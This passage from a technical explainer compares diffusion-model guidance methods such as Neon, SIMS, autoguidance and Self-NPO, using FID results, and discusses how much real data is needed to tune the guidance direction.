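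Steering away from a worse model does not always help. Neon gave no improvement on CIFAR-10 when it used corrupted photographs instead of synthetic images. Samples from other kinds of model helped, but less than the model's own. FID fell from 1.97 to 1.38 with the model's own samples, to 1.59 with a flow-matching model's and to 1.80 with a few-step generator's. The useful signal therefore seems to come from errors that generative models tend to share.

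However, the worse model does not have to be trained on synthetic data. A related method called autoguidance steers away from a smaller model, trained less thoroughly and only on real images. On ImageNet-512, it reached 1.34, compared with 1.73 for SIMS with a base model of the same size.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training data in *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples*. They left a trained diffusion model unchanged and added a small network that turns the output of an early layer into a rough version of the final image. During sampling, they pushed each prediction away from the rough version and toward finer detail. The table gives FID on ImageNet for their largest model at 256 pixels.

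| | No added network | Trained on real images | Trained on the model's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without classifier-free guidance | 7.15 | 2.51 | 2.26 |
| With classifier-free guidance | 1.86 | 1.78 | 1.67 |

Fu and colleagues found that training the added network on synthetic images worked better than training it on real ones in 11 of the 12 settings they tried. This is possible because the network helps through its errors rather than by adding information about photographs. Guidance from the network trained on synthetic images also brought the amount of fine detail closest to that of real photographs. Without classifier-free guidance, however, training the network on real images gave about 95 percent of the improvement. Most of that gain came from comparing a rough prediction with a better one, and the real images used to train the rough one were already in the original model's training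 data.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-NPO*, apply a similar idea to human preferences. They train a diffusion model on its own partly generated output to obtain a negative example for guidance, without human labels or a reward model. They report results comparable to an earlier method that used preference data, with less than 1 percent of its training compute. But as with curated samples, images that people prefer are not necessarily closer to the target distribution.

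### The real data needed to choose the direction

Neon needs no real images for fine-tuning, but the researchers chose ω and the length of fine-tuning to minimize FID, which requires statistics from real images. SIMS relies on the same kind of tuning. A few tuned numbers hold too little information to describe what a fox looks like, but they can set whether the model's distribution becomes wider or narrower, and the model's own samples don't show which change is needed. If self-training had helped, the search could have chosen a negative ω.

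For a Gaussian, this choice requires real points that the model has not seen, but not many of them. The ratio in the trace criterion is the average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x/d over real points x, after subtracting the mean. If Σ is the covariance of the training points and the developer averages over those same points, the ratio is always exactly 1, whether the model is too narrow or too wide. With m new points, the standard error is about √(2/(dm)) when the ratio is near 1. In two dimensions, 100 new points give a standard error of 0.1, which is enough to tell Goyal and Yadav's narrow models from the target fairly reliably, but not the wide ones. In 100 dimensions, the same number of points gives a standard error of 0.014.
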